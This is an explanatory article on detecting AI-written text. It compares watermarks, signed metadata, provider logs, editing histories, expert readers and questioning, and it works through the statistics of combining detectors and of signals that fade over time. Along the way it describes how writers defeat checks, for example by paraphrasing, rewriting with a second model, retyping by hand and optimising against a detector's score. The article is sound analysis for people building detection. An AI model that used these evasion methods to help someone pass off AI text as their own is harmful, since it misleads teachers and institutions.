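Xiang Li, the textGrain paper's first author, told Fan that the watermark mainly works against people who paste AI text without changing it. In some watermarks, such as the older Gumbel-max, the key fully determines each word, so the same prompt can produce the same answer every time. textGrain leaves part of the choice random even when the key is fixed, and it limits how much randomness the watermark may use up. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) proves that this design makes edited text harder to identify than it is under Gumbel-max.

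Their result concerns very long texts of n tokens. A share n^(−p) of the positions keeps the watermark after editing, and at each position the words other than the likeliest have a combined probability of about n^(−q). In their basic setting, detection is possible in principle if

p + q < 1/2 for textGrain, and 2p + q < 1 for Gumbel-max.

In a text of 10,000 tokens with q = 0.2, the less likely words have about 16% of the probability. The limits are then p = 0.3 for textGrain and p = 0.4 for Gumbel-max, so detection requires roughly 6% of positions to keep their watermark with textGrain and 2.5% with Gumbel-max. The theorem ignores constant factors, so these figures illustrate the difference but aren't real detection limits. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a watermark that preserves as much randomness as textGrain but remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not, so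 the loss comes from textGrain's particular design.

Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, reports detection rates of 91% to 95% for another watermark at a false positive rate of 0.1%. These rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because detection depends heavily on the text's length and subject.

A watermark is useful for detection only if the provider marks the text and lets somebody test for the mark. OpenAI was slow to mark its text. According to a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, the company had by then had a text watermark ready for about a year. Under its 2026 plan, OpenAI marks eligible ChatGPT text in the European Union by default, and business customers elsewhere can switch the watermark on for text they generate through its API. Anthropic marks text from supported models worldwide.

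Neither company has opened its text detector to the public. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic admits some regulators, news media, educational organisations and others. Li explained to Fan that with unlimited access, people could keep revising and resubmitting a text until the watermark disappeared. A school without access can't check texts for the watermark.

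### Signed metadata and the EU Code

Signed metadata is a note attached to a file, recording where the file came from. A cryptographic signature lets software check who issued the note and whether anyone has altered it. Many companies use a shared standard called C2PA, and Anthropic offers a free public tool that checks the notes Claude attaches to supported files.

A valid signature is stronger evidence than a style score, because a person's file is very unlikely to acquire one by accident. But it proves only that a system processed the file, since Claude can attach a signed note to a document that a person wrote and only asked it to convert. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes and screenshots among the ways such notes are easily lost. Text pasted into an essay or a web form carries no file metadata.

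The European Union's Code of Practice on AI-generated content, published on 10 June 2026, combines metadata with watermarks. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the Code as a voluntary guide to duties under the AI Act that apply from 2 August 2026. According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations have signed the Code.

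WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code states no single marking method is reliable enough at present, and that signatories must use at least two in most cases. They must add signed, time-stamped metadata to formats that support it, such as PDFs and images, and an imperceptible watermark to the content itself. Text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) is exempt from the watermark.

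Metadata and a watermark complement each other because, as Fan points out, metadata can survive a rewrite of a document's text but not copying or a change of format, while a watermark survives a change of format but not a paraphrase. Free-form text can't carry metadata, however, so a paragraph from a chatbot has only its watermark, and a short answer may have no mark at all. Detection is still unreliable at 200 tokens, where OpenAI's test missed about a fifth of the psychology passages.

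### A provider's log of its outputs

A provider can also log everything its model writes and search the logs when somebody submits a suspicious text. This doesn't require the model to write any differently. A European Commission study (May 2026) of ways to mark and identify AI text treats logging as a separate method, alongside watermarking, metadata, structural marking and detection. The Code leaves logging optional.

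Searching a log of a model's outputs can still identify a text after it has been paraphrased, because the search can compare meaning as well as wording. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) stored 15 million texts from one model and searched them for the sources of paraphrased versions. The search identified 80% to 97% of the paraphrases while flagging 1% of human texts.

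Commercial providers produce far more than 15 million texts, and a larger log creates more opportunities for false matches. If the chance that a human text falsely matches any one entry is f, and the log has N entries, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

provided that the comparisons are independent. With an f of one in a billion, about 10% of human texts would match something in a log of 100 million entries, and 63% would match something in a log of a billion. The provider can demand a closer match to prevent this, but the search will then find fewer rewritten texts. It can also narrow the search by date, since a text can't have come from an answer that the model gave later.

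A match in a provider's log doesn't prove that the model composed the text. If a student pastes in a finished essay for proofreading, the log will contain a nearly identical version as the model's output. The provider could check for this by comparing the output with the student's prompt, but it would have to store prompts too. Storing them makes logs more intrusive than watermarks, which Anthropic says carry no information about users. Users may also reasonably expect deleted conversations to be gone. A log covers only its own provider's models.

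### Drafts and editing history

Drafts and editing histories show how a text was written. Many word processors save earlier versions of a document, and some classroom software records individual keystrokes. These records can show whether four pages appeared in a single step or grew over a week. Rewording an AI text before pasting it in doesn't hide the paste, and the history looks much the same whichever model wrote the text.

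A keystroke record can distinguish composing from copying fairly well when nobody is trying to disguise the difference. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley, Tian and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that separated essays composed at the keyboard from copied ones with 99% accuracy. People who were composing paused more before words and sentences, and they inserted and deleted more text.

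That accuracy applies to ordinary copying. Pauses and deletions correlate with composing, just as perplexity correlates with machine authorship, but a person who knows they will be examined can produce them deliberately. Software can also enter prepared text gradually, with delays and corrections, and a model can write plausible earlier drafts. A test of an editing-history check should therefore include people trying to imitate composition and report how many of them pass at a fixed false positive rate.

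Honest writers can also leave suspicious editing histories. Some draft on paper, dictate, or write in one program and paste the result into another, so a missing history is weak evidence of AI use, especially if nobody told the writer to keep one. A detailed history is better evidence in the writer's favour, particularly when the argument changes between drafts and the notes and sources fit those changes, but it can't show whether the writer had an AI tool open on another screen.

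The operator needs the writer's cooperation and software that keeps the record. Schools can arrange this before an assignment, but a publisher that receives an unsolicited manuscript usually can't, and a platform checking anonymous posts has no access to drafts.

### Experienced human readers

Some people can recognise AI writing far better than others. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks…*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to read 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them AI-generated, decide whether a person or a model had written each one, and explain their decisions. The researchers had paraphrased some of the AI articles and had a model rewrite others to seem more human.

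Readers who rarely used language models did little better than guessing. Five readers who often used them for writing were much more accurate, and their majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, a better result than most of the commercial and open detectors in the study. The readers' explanations often mentioned words typical of AI, but also formality, originality and clarity.

The figure of one error in 300 is for a panel of five, and one experienced reader would make more mistakes. If five readers were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 99.1% of the time. The number of articles also limits what the study can establish about false accusations, because a panel that made no mistakes on 150 human articles could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 2%. Teachers who are confident they can recognise AI writing may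 not be able to, so an institution should test its own readers on texts of known origin.

Human readers can judge a text without anything from the model's provider, and they can notice an empty argument that a perplexity score would miss. But they also rely on some of the same signs as trained classifiers, so a change in AI vocabulary could affect both. Readers should give their verdicts before they see a detector's score, because knowing the score may lead them to agree with it.

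### Questioning the author

An examiner can ask a student to explain an argument, justify a choice of source or extend a point that the essay makes briefly. This tests whether the student understands the text and doesn't depend on the wording, the file or the editing history, so the methods that hide AI use from other checks don't directly help.

Whether a student understands an essay doesn't reliably show whether they wrote it, though. A student can study an AI-written essay until they can defend it, and an honest student may forget why they chose a phrase two months ago. The check works best when the questions concern knowledge the assignment was supposed to develop, because a poor answer then matters regardless of who wrote the essay.

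Questioning and a style detector can wrongly flag the same writers, even though they use different evidence. The detectors Liang and colleagues tested flagged many essays by second-language writers. Some of those writers would also find it hard to answer questions aloud in English, especially under suspicion. An examiner who treated their hesitation as confirming the detector's flag could count the same difficulty with English twice. Written questions, or an interview in another language, would reduce this risk.

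### Which evidence survives which event

The following table assumes that the text's provider added a watermark and kept a log, except in the last column. In that column, the text comes from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and the person running it adds no watermark. They could add one with SynthID Text, which Google has released as open-source software, but watermarking is a step in generating the text and they can skip it. The entries for style, watermarks and logs draw partly on the experiments described above. Most of the others are inferences from how each check works.

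| Evidence | Light editing | Rewrite by a second model | Translation | Copying out by hand | Unmarked open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and predictability | Weakened | Often lost | Uncertain | Survives | Present, but varies by model |
| Watermark | Weakened | Lost | Lost | Survives | Absent |
| Signed file metadata | Survives if the file does | Lost | Lost | Lost | Absent |
| Provider's log | Survives | Mostly survives | Lost unless the search works across languages | Survives | Absent |
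| Editing history | Survives | Survives | Survives | Weakened or lost | Survives |
| Experienced readers | Mostly survives | Mostly survives | Uncertain | Survives | Uncertain |
| Questioning the author | Survives | Survives | Survives | Mostly survives | Survives |

A rewrite or translation by a second model removes the first model's watermark, but the second model may add its own. The operator can find that mark only with access to the second provider's detector. Copying the text out by hand, by contrast, leaves every word in place, so the watermark and the style remain, but it replaces a single paste with hours of real typing.

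The next table shows which member of a pair would still provide useful evidence after each event.

| Pair | Light editing | Rewrite by a second model | Translation | Copying out by hand | Unmarked open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark and file metadata | Both | Neither | Neither | Watermark | Neither |
| Watermark and style | Both | Neither reliably | Neither reliably | Both | Style |
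| Watermark and log | Both | Log | Neither reliably | Both | Neither |
| Watermark and editing history | Both | History | History | Watermark | History |
| Style and editing history | Both | History | History | Style | Both |
| Log and editing history | Both | Both | History | Log | History |

The EU Code pairs a watermark with metadata, and both kinds of evidence are lost in three of the five columns. Every pair that includes an editing history keeps at least one kind. For a school that can require students to keep drafts, an editing history therefore complements a text detector better than a second text detector would. A platform that sees only anonymous posts can't check editing histories and may have to rely on style, with watermark tests where providers grant access.

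Several checks can also fail at once. If a student has a second model reword an essay and then types it out by hand, the rewording removes the watermark and the typing disguises the document's edit history. The first provider's log might still contain a match, and a reader or an interview might still raise doubts. If the student instead types out text from an open-weight model that has no watermark, there is no log to search, and the operator can use only stylistic analysis, human readers and questioning.

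## Combining results and setting error limits

An operator who runs several checks on a text needs a rule for turning the results into one decision. The "any" rule flags a text if at least one check flags it, and the "all" rule flags it only if every check does. The operator can also combine the checks' scores into a single score and set a threshold for it, or multiply likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly each result favours AI authorship over human authorship.

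Suppose an operator has two checks that fail independently, each catching 90% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. The two counting rules then give

"any" catches 1 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 99% and wrongly flags 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

"all" catches 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% and wrongly flags 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

Now suppose writers optimise against one check until it catches only 2% of AI texts, while the other check is unaffected. The "any" rule still catches 1 − 0.98 × 0.10 = 90.2% of AI texts, but the "all" rule catches only 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%, because a text that evades either check evades the rule.

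The "all" rule does better when a check wrongly flags many human texts. Invisible characters made the log-probability detector in Shill and Nandi's test flag 98% of human documents. If one check flagged every human text, the "any" rule would also flag every one, while the "all" rule would flag 1%.

With a third independent check of the same quality, the operator could require at least two of the three to flag a text. This rule works reasonably well in both situations.

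| Rule | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | AI texts caught if one check falls to 2% | Human texts flagged if one check flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90% | 1% | 2% | 100% |
| Any of two | 99% | 1.99% | 90.2% | 100% |
| All of two | 81% | 0.01% | 1.8% | 1% |
| At least two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% | 81.4% | 1.99% |

### Keeping the total false positive rate at 1%

The table makes the "any" rule look better than it is, because that rule wrongly flags twice as many human texts as a single check. Under this rule, an operator with a 1% cap on false flags has to tighten both thresholds until each check wrongly flags only about 0.5% of human texts, since 1 − 0.995 × 0.995 is about 1%. The "all" rule lets the operator loosen the thresholds, because two independent checks that each flag 10% of human texts would both flag only 1% of them.

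The effect on detection depends on how the scores are distributed. The next table assumes normal distributions with equal spread, as in the earlier example of a writer choosing among ten drafts. It also includes a merged score, the plain average of the two checks' scores. Each rule has a total false positive rate of 1%.

| Rule | AI texts caught | AI texts caught after optimisation against one check |
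|---|---|---|
| Any | 97.7% | 85% |
| All | 98.0% | 15% |
| Average of the two scores | 99.7% | 66% |

When the rules are set to flag the same share of human texts, they perform about equally on ordinary text. The averaged score does slightly better because it can catch a text that narrowly passes both checks. After optimisation against one check, the "any" rule performs best by a wide margin, but its detection rate on ordinary text is about two percentage points lower than that of the averaged score.

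If a text is flagged whenever any check flags it, the false positive rate rises with the number of checks. With 23 independent checks that each flagged 1% of human texts, this "any" rule would flag 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, ran this experiment with 23 classifiers, each trained to recognise scientific abstracts rewritten by a different model. The "any" rule flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, less than 21% because the classifiers' false positives partly overlapped.

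They then set one threshold for all 23 classifiers together. For each abstract, they ranked each classifier's score against that classifier's scores for human text, and took the highest of the 23 ranks. They set the threshold so that only 1% of human abstracts in a separate sample exceeded it. On new human abstracts, the false positive rate was 1.1%. The median detection rate across the 23 models remained 99.3%, but the share of abstracts by the newest model, Meta's Muse-Glimmer, that went undetected rose from 1.4% to 16.4%.

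Setting the error limit on the combined result is safer than dividing it among the checks. It needs no assumption about whether the checks fail independently, because the sample of human texts already reflects any overlap in their errors. It also needs less data. To keep 23 independent checks within 1% overall, each could flag only about 0.04% of human texts, or two in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to set a threshold reliably.

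Nakajima and Mizuno also trained a single classifier on rewrites from all 23 models. It flagged 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, about twice as many as the 23 separate classifiers missed with a common threshold.

One badly calibrated check can ruin the "any" rule. In *Style as a Confound*, false positive rates on the same human academic texts from 2018 to 2022 ranged from under 1% for some detectors to nearly 100% for others. An operator who added one of the worst to a panel would flag almost everybody. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that in the TOEFL test by Liang and colleagues, 89 of the 91 human essays were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors. All seven flagged 18 of the essays, so even the "all" rule would have wrongly flagged 20% of the writers.

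An institution that uses only one check can also end up applying the "any" rule. If a university investigates applicants when any of their four essays is flagged, a 1% false positive rate per essay becomes 3.9% per applicant, assuming independent errors. For a student who submits 40 assignments during a degree, the chance of at least one false flag is 33%. In practice, the false flags would probably be concentrated on fewer people, because some writers' prose is consistently predictable. An institution should therefore state its false positive limit per person as well as per text.

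Checks that respond to different traces seldom produce the same false positives, but they may also seldom detect the same AI material, so requiring them to agree can miss most of it. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images. When a flag from any one of three detectors was enough, the false positive rate was 20.7%. It fell to 1.7% when two had to agree and to zero when all three did. On a smaller set, the two most dissimilar detectors produced no joint false positives, but they agreed on only 15 of the 200 AI images.

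### Likelihood ratios and base rates

Counting rules treat every flag alike, although a flag from an accurate check is stronger evidence than one from a poor check. A likelihood ratio gives each result its proper weight:

likelihood ratio = share of AI texts with this result / share of human texts with this result

In the worked case, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so it is 90 times as likely for an AI text as for a human one. A clean result (no flag) has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1, so it is about ten times as likely for a human text as for an AI one.

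To find the probability that a text is AI-written, the operator also needs the base rate, the share of AI texts among all those checked. If it is 5%, the odds of AI authorship before any check are 1 to 19. If the checks fail independently, the operator can multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio of each result. A single flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 gives odds of 90 to 19, a probability of 83%.

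Counting texts gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 texts, 500 are AI-written, and the check flags 450 of them. It also flags 95 of the 9,500 human-written texts. So 450 of the 545 flagged texts, or 83%, are AI-written.

| Results | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of AI authorship, 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| One check run, and it flags the text | 90 | 83% |
| Two checks run, both flag | 8,100 | 99.8% |
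| Two checks run, one flags | 9.1 | 32% |
| Two checks run, neither flags | 0.01 | 0.05% |

If one check flags a text and a second does not, the probability that the text is AI-written is 32%, compared with 83% from the flag alone, so the text is more likely to be human-written. The "any" rule treats such a text the same as one that both checks flag. An operator who runs checks until one flags the text, and then reports only that flag, will greatly overstate the evidence.

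The base rate, meaning the share of essays that are AI-written, can affect how far a flag can be trusted as much as the detector's accuracy does. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of the essays are AI-written, only 16% of its flags are correct. If half are, 95% of its flags are correct. Nobody knows the true rate in a particular class, so an institution should calculate the probability that a flag is correct for several plausible rates. With the better check in the worked case, a base rate of 1% would reduce the probability that an essay is AI-written after one flag from 83% to 48%.

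A displayed score such as "98% AI-generated" can't replace this calculation. Schnell notes that it may be a rescaled model output, an estimate of how many sentences look AI-written, or a probability calibrated on a collection with a different base rate. If the score is a probability calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts, 98% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49. At a base rate of 5%, the probability that the text is AI-generated is then 72%.

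### Where the ratios come from

A likelihood ratio is only as accurate as the two rates used to calculate it, and the false positive rate affects what a flag means more. Visokay and colleagues set their open Pangram classifier to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark collection. It flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual pages. It caught 72% of the AI texts in the RAID benchmark. If it caught the same share on the web, a flag's likelihood ratio would be 72 at the intended 1% false positive rate, 16 on English pages and 2.5 on bilingual pages. If 5% of the texts checked were AI-generated, the probability that a flagged text was AI-generated would be 79%, 46% and 12% respectively.

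Even among English pages, the ratio varies by type of site. The same classifier wrongly flagged 5.2% of pages on .com domains and 2.2% on .edu domains, while Binoculars wrongly flagged 3.0% and 4.9%, so neither detector's flag was stronger evidence on both.

Operators can reduce this problem by choosing thresholds using human writing from their own setting. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) did this for Kazakh. Zero-shot detectors with thresholds chosen using human-written Kazakh text flagged between 0.6% and 1.4% of new human passages, close to the 1% target, though they missed much of the AI text. Two classifiers left at their default threshold flagged 7.6% and 9.9% of human passages.

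The true positive rate is harder to measure than the false positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* checked its detectors' false positive rates on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. It could not measure how many AI essays the detectors missed, because nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. An institution can therefore measure how often its checks wrongly flag its own honest writers, but it usually has to estimate the true positive rate, which is the one that optimisation lowers, from texts it generates itself.

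### When a clean result stops being evidence

In the worked case, a clean result originally favours human authorship by about ten to one, which reduces the probability of AI authorship from 5% to 0.5%. Once optimisation has cut the check's true positive rate to 2%, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 / 0.99, or about 0.99. AI texts and human texts now pass almost equally often, so a clean result reduces the probability of AI authorship only from 5% to 4.95%.

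If the operator keeps using the old ratio, the combined result will also be wrong. Suppose the intact check flags a text and the worn-out one passes it. The correct probability that the text is AI-generated is 82%, almost the same as if the operator had never run the worn-out check. With the old ratio, the operator would calculate 32% and might drop the case.

These figures assume that every AI text has been optimised. If only half have, the worn-out check catches 46% of AI texts overall, and a clean result favours human authorship by about 1.8 to one. A partly worn-out check can therefore still flag many AI texts correctly even though its clean results have lost most of their value as evidence.

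In Shill and Nandi's test, synonym replacement cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. Before the replacement, a clean result favoured human authorship by nearly four to one; afterwards, it did so by only about 1.4 to one. Detection rates for trained classifiers fell less, from 24% to 16% for RADAR and from 23% to 17% for a RoBERTa classifier. But these classifiers missed most AI text even before the replacement, so a clean result from them was already weak evidence of human authorship.

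### Why two flags can be weaker than they look

The 99.8% figure for two flags holds only if the two checks' false positives are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.4, the joint error formula gives a joint false positive rate of 0.41% instead of 0.01%. The likelihood ratio of two flags then falls from 8,100 to about 200, and the probability of AI authorship falls from 99.8% to 91%. One double flag in 11 or 12 would be a false accusation, compared with about one in 430 under independence.

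The first check wrongly flags 95 of the 9,500 human texts. A second check with independent errors would confirm about one of those flags. If the two checks' errors had a correlation of 0.4, it would confirm about 39, because the texts that the first check gets wrong are also difficult for the second. Judging a confirmation therefore requires the second check's false positive rate on human texts that the first check has already flagged, rather than its rate on all human texts.

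Even a correlation of 0.1 would lower the probability after two flags to 97.5%. A test on 3,000 human texts that finds no joint false positives can't rule this out. Its result is compatible with a joint false positive rate of 0.1%, which would make the probability 97.7%, so the operator can't safely claim a higher figure.

When two detectors tend to miss the same AI texts, two clean results are weaker evidence of human authorship than they seem. This was true of the two detectors that Visokay and colleagues combined. Based on their joint miss rate on RAID and their false positive rates on English pages, two clean results favour human authorship by about seven to one. Multiplying the detectors' separate ratios, which assumes their errors are independent, gives 12 to one. Visokay and colleagues note that their model gives too much weight to joint misses and so tends to underestimate how much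 AI text is on the web.

### A merged score as a single target

Merging scores keeps information that a yes-or-no flag discards, and it did best on ordinary text in the comparison above. But if an opponent can submit texts and see the merged score, they can optimise against it just as they would against a single detector's score. They don't need to know how many checks are behind it or how each one works, because the merged score shows whether a change has helped overall. Ranganath and Ramesh trained their rewriting model against a merged score of this kind, and afterwards both detectors behind it caught almost no AI text.

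A simple average also allows a very low score on one check to cancel a high score on another. Suppose optimisation lowered one check's AUROC in the worked case to 0.1, so that AI texts usually scored as more human than human texts, and left the other check unaffected. At a 1% false positive rate, the average would then catch only about 15% of AI texts, while the "any" rule would still catch 85%. An operator who prefers to merge scores can limit the cancelling by treating all scores below some level as equal.

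If the operator multiplies likelihood ratios computed from detailed scores and publishes the product, an opponent can optimise against that too. Hiding the product gives the same limited protection as hiding a single detector's score.

The "any" rule doesn't protect against an opponent who can see all the checks either, as research on image classifiers showed years earlier. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether several weak defences against such images would together make a strong one. They combined three separately developed detectors with the "any" rule and gave the attacker full knowledge of all three.

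The attack still succeeded. The average change needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three (on a scale that adds up the changes to individual pixels), but remained imperceptible. Images made to fool one detector often fooled the others, although this depended heavily on the pair. In one pair, 96% of the images made to fool the first detector also fooled the second, but only 21% did so in the other direction.

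Warren He and colleagues concluded that combining weak defences is not enough to make a strong one. The result transfers to text only in part. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, whereas replacing a word may change the meaning, and few people who want to get an essay past a detector have access to its internal workings. All three image detectors also relied on the same image, with one examining the image itself and the other two examining the classifier's internal response to it. The experiment didn't test how an attacker would fare against a panel that included a check on different evidence, such as an editing history.

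### Two tests of merged detectors under paraphrase

Shportko and Verbitsky combined Binoculars, a RoBERTa classifier and five simple text features, such as average word length and variation in sentence length, to detect AI text. They used stacking, in which a separate program is trained on examples to combine the detectors' outputs. They tested all seven combinations, first on ordinary text and then on 201 AI texts paraphrased by a commercial tool, alongside 201 human texts.

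| Combination | F1, ordinary text | F1, after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Text features | 0.721 | 0.668 |
| RoBERTa and Binoculars | 0.764 | 0.577 |
| Text features and Binoculars | 0.804 | 0.634 |
| Text features and RoBERTa | 0.764 | 0.651 |
| All three | 0.806 | 0.672 |

The full combination scored highest on ordinary text, at 0.806. After paraphrasing, its score fell to 0.672, almost the same as the 0.668 for the text features alone. A gap of 0.004 on 402 texts is far too small to rank them. The drop probably occurred because the stacking program had learned to rely on Binoculars, which was useful on ordinary text but lost the most under paraphrasing.

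The loss may have been more serious than it appears from the F1 scores. On a collection with equal numbers of human and AI texts, a detector that flagged every text would have an F1 score of 0.667. The combination may not have done this, but F1 alone can't show that it did anything more useful.

Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025) found a clearer benefit in a later study, *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*. They took a weighted average of the outputs of a RoBERTa classifier, a detector similar to DetectGPT and a classifier based on style features. They chose the weights on a validation set of student essays and AI text, giving RoBERTa a little over half the total. On 1,000 paraphrased AI texts, the weighted average was correct 87.3% of the time, compared with 73.1% for RoBERTa alone and 75.5% for the DetectGPT-like method. The gain of 14.2 percentage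 points reported in the paper is over RoBERTa. The gain over the DetectGPT-like method, the better of those two detectors, was 11.8 points.

Merging reduced the effect of paraphrasing but did not remove it. The same average caught 95.3% of unparaphrased text from GPT-3.5, one of the models it was trained on. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile, because Kristanto and colleagues report that the average caught 93.1% of all AI texts in the main test, which is higher than its rate for any of the three groups that make up those texts (91.6%, 90.9% and 87.3%).

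The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different paraphrasers. Shportko and Verbitsky used a commercial tool advertised for evading detectors, while Kristanto and colleagues used PEGASUS, a model not built for evasion. Neither study let an opponent optimise against the merged score, so even the better result is weak evidence of how well the combination would work once writers could query it.

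False positives remain the main obstacle to using the later system. It flagged 5.8% of human-written scientific articles, which is less than RoBERTa's 8.9% but still high. For paraphrased AI text, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 15. At a 5% base rate, a flagged scientific article would have a 44% probability of being AI-generated, so most flagged articles would be human-written.

Merging detectors' results may work better when the evidence lies in a text's meaning. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined several detectors of hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. Their system uses a language model to reword each post several times, then weights every detector's result on every version. They trained it partly on deliberately altered posts and report better accuracy under attack. Rewording a threat leaves it a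 threat, but it can erase the traces of who wrote the text, as happened when Shill and Nandi tried paraphrase as a defence for authorship detectors.

### What a flag should trigger

A flag from any text-based check should lead to a different kind of check before anyone makes an accusation. In the worked case, with a 5% base rate, the "any" rule would flag 684 of 10,000 texts, including 189 written by humans. Accusing all 684 writers would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. However, the rule is useful as a trigger for review because it continues to work after one check becomes ineffective.

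Suppose the operator follows each flag with a third check that uses different evidence and also catches 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts. Both stages would then flag about 446 of the 500 AI texts and two of the 9,500 human texts. If the detection rate of one of the first two checks fell to 2%, the process would still catch about 406 AI texts, or 81%, and wrongly flag two human texts. With that weakened check, an "all" rule requiring both of the first two checks to flag a text would reduce the number of AI texts caught to about eight.

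This calculation uses an optimistic error rate for the third check. Few institutions have measured the error rates of their interviews or reviews of editing history. If an interview wrongly failed 10% of honest writers, 19 would face an accusation instead of two. Reviewers should also not count missing evidence, such as a lack of drafts, as a second flag.

A second text detector is a poor choice for the follow-up because it examines the same words and may repeat the same mistake. It also can't establish whether the writer broke a rule. In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram and GPTZero both flagged many human abstracts that a model had only polished, and agreement between them would not show whether the rules allowed that help. Schnell distinguishes between judging that a text resembles AI writing, attributing it to a particular process, and certifying that a particular person wrote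 it under particular conditions. A detector's score is mainly evidence of resemblance, but an accusation of misconduct usually concerns a person and the conditions they worked under.

Some institutions already act on text detection alone or nearly so. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, a leading computer science conference screened every submission to one of its tracks with a commercial detector in 2026 and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, without review. Kristanto and colleagues more cautiously recommend manual review for very high scores and a conversation about writing practices, rather than discipline, for intermediate ones. Whichever scores an institution acts on, the reviewer should see the results of every check the institution ran, including those that did not flag the text, with error rates measured on similar writing.

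## Noticing that a signal is wearing out

An operator measures a check's error rates on writing from a particular time, and those rates go out of date as AI and human writing change. Drift is any such change that alters what a signal's score means. It is easy to miss because submitted texts don't come labelled as AI or human, so a detector that has stopped catching AI essays produces the same results as one checking honest students' work.

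### Three kinds of drift

New models write differently from old ones, people adapt their writing, and evaders target the detector. The table shows how each of these changes affects the scores, where a higher score means the text looks more machine-like.

| Kind of drift | Scores of human text | Scores of AI text | Where it becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models | Unchanged at first | Move either way, for the new model only | Fresh output from that model |
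| People adapt | Rise if people pick up AI habits, fall if they avoid them | Fall where users edit out known habits | Recent human writing |
| Evaders target the detector | Mostly unchanged | Fall sharply, for evaders' texts only | Rewritten AI texts and real submissions |

A signal's usefulness can change when a new model is released. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models write papers from the titles and abstracts of 200 language-technology papers published in 2019. The phrase "rather than" appeared 0.11 times per 1,000 words in the original papers, 0.08 times in those by GPT-4o, from 2024, and 1.98 times in those by the much newer GPT-6-sol. Counting the phrase would therefore have been useless for detecting GPT-4o's papers but a strong check for GPT-6-sol's.

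The human baseline may also have shifted. Papers in the same field from 2026 use the phrase about seven times as often as those from 2019. GPT-6-sol used it 18 times as often as the 2019 authors, but only about twice as often as the 2026 authors when it wrote from the titles and abstracts of their papers. Many of the 2026 authors probably had AI help, and others may have picked up the habit from reading AI text. Either way, an operator who compares AI output only with old human writing will overrate the signal.

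People can also move away from AI habits. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), participants took turns editing a news article to make it read as more clearly human than the writing of a simulated model, which absorbed the earlier participants' strategies. They kept finding changes to make, but the texts' vocabulary grew steadily less varied. A narrow vocabulary tends to make text predictable, so people who try hard to sound human could look more machine-like to a perplexity detector. That last step is an inference from how perplexity works.

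Evasion is the hardest kind of drift to notice when testing a detector on texts of known origin. Suppose an operator generates 200 essays a month with an ordinary chatbot and the detector catches 90% of them. That detection rate will stay at 90% even if half the students being checked have found a tool that gets every essay past the detector. The test sample has to include AI essays rewritten with current evasion tools, and even then it covers only the tools the operator knows about.

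### The rise and fall of "delve"

The word "delve" is the best-documented example of a fading signal. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found it in 0.46% of publications in the Dimensions database in 2022 and in 4.3% in 2024. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words month by month in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv and found that "delve" peaked in the first three months of 2024 and began to fall in April.

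Thelwall and Kousha (2026) provide a newer count in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, based on the full texts of 1.25 million articles published by MDPI. The table gives the share of articles containing each word.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 4.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
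| underscores | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |

Of the 80 terms tracked, 30 became less common in 2025. If AI caused the whole increase in "delve" since 2021, it accounted for the word in about 90% of the articles that contained it in 2024 and 78% in 2025. By 2025 the word was much rarer and somewhat weaker evidence of AI use.

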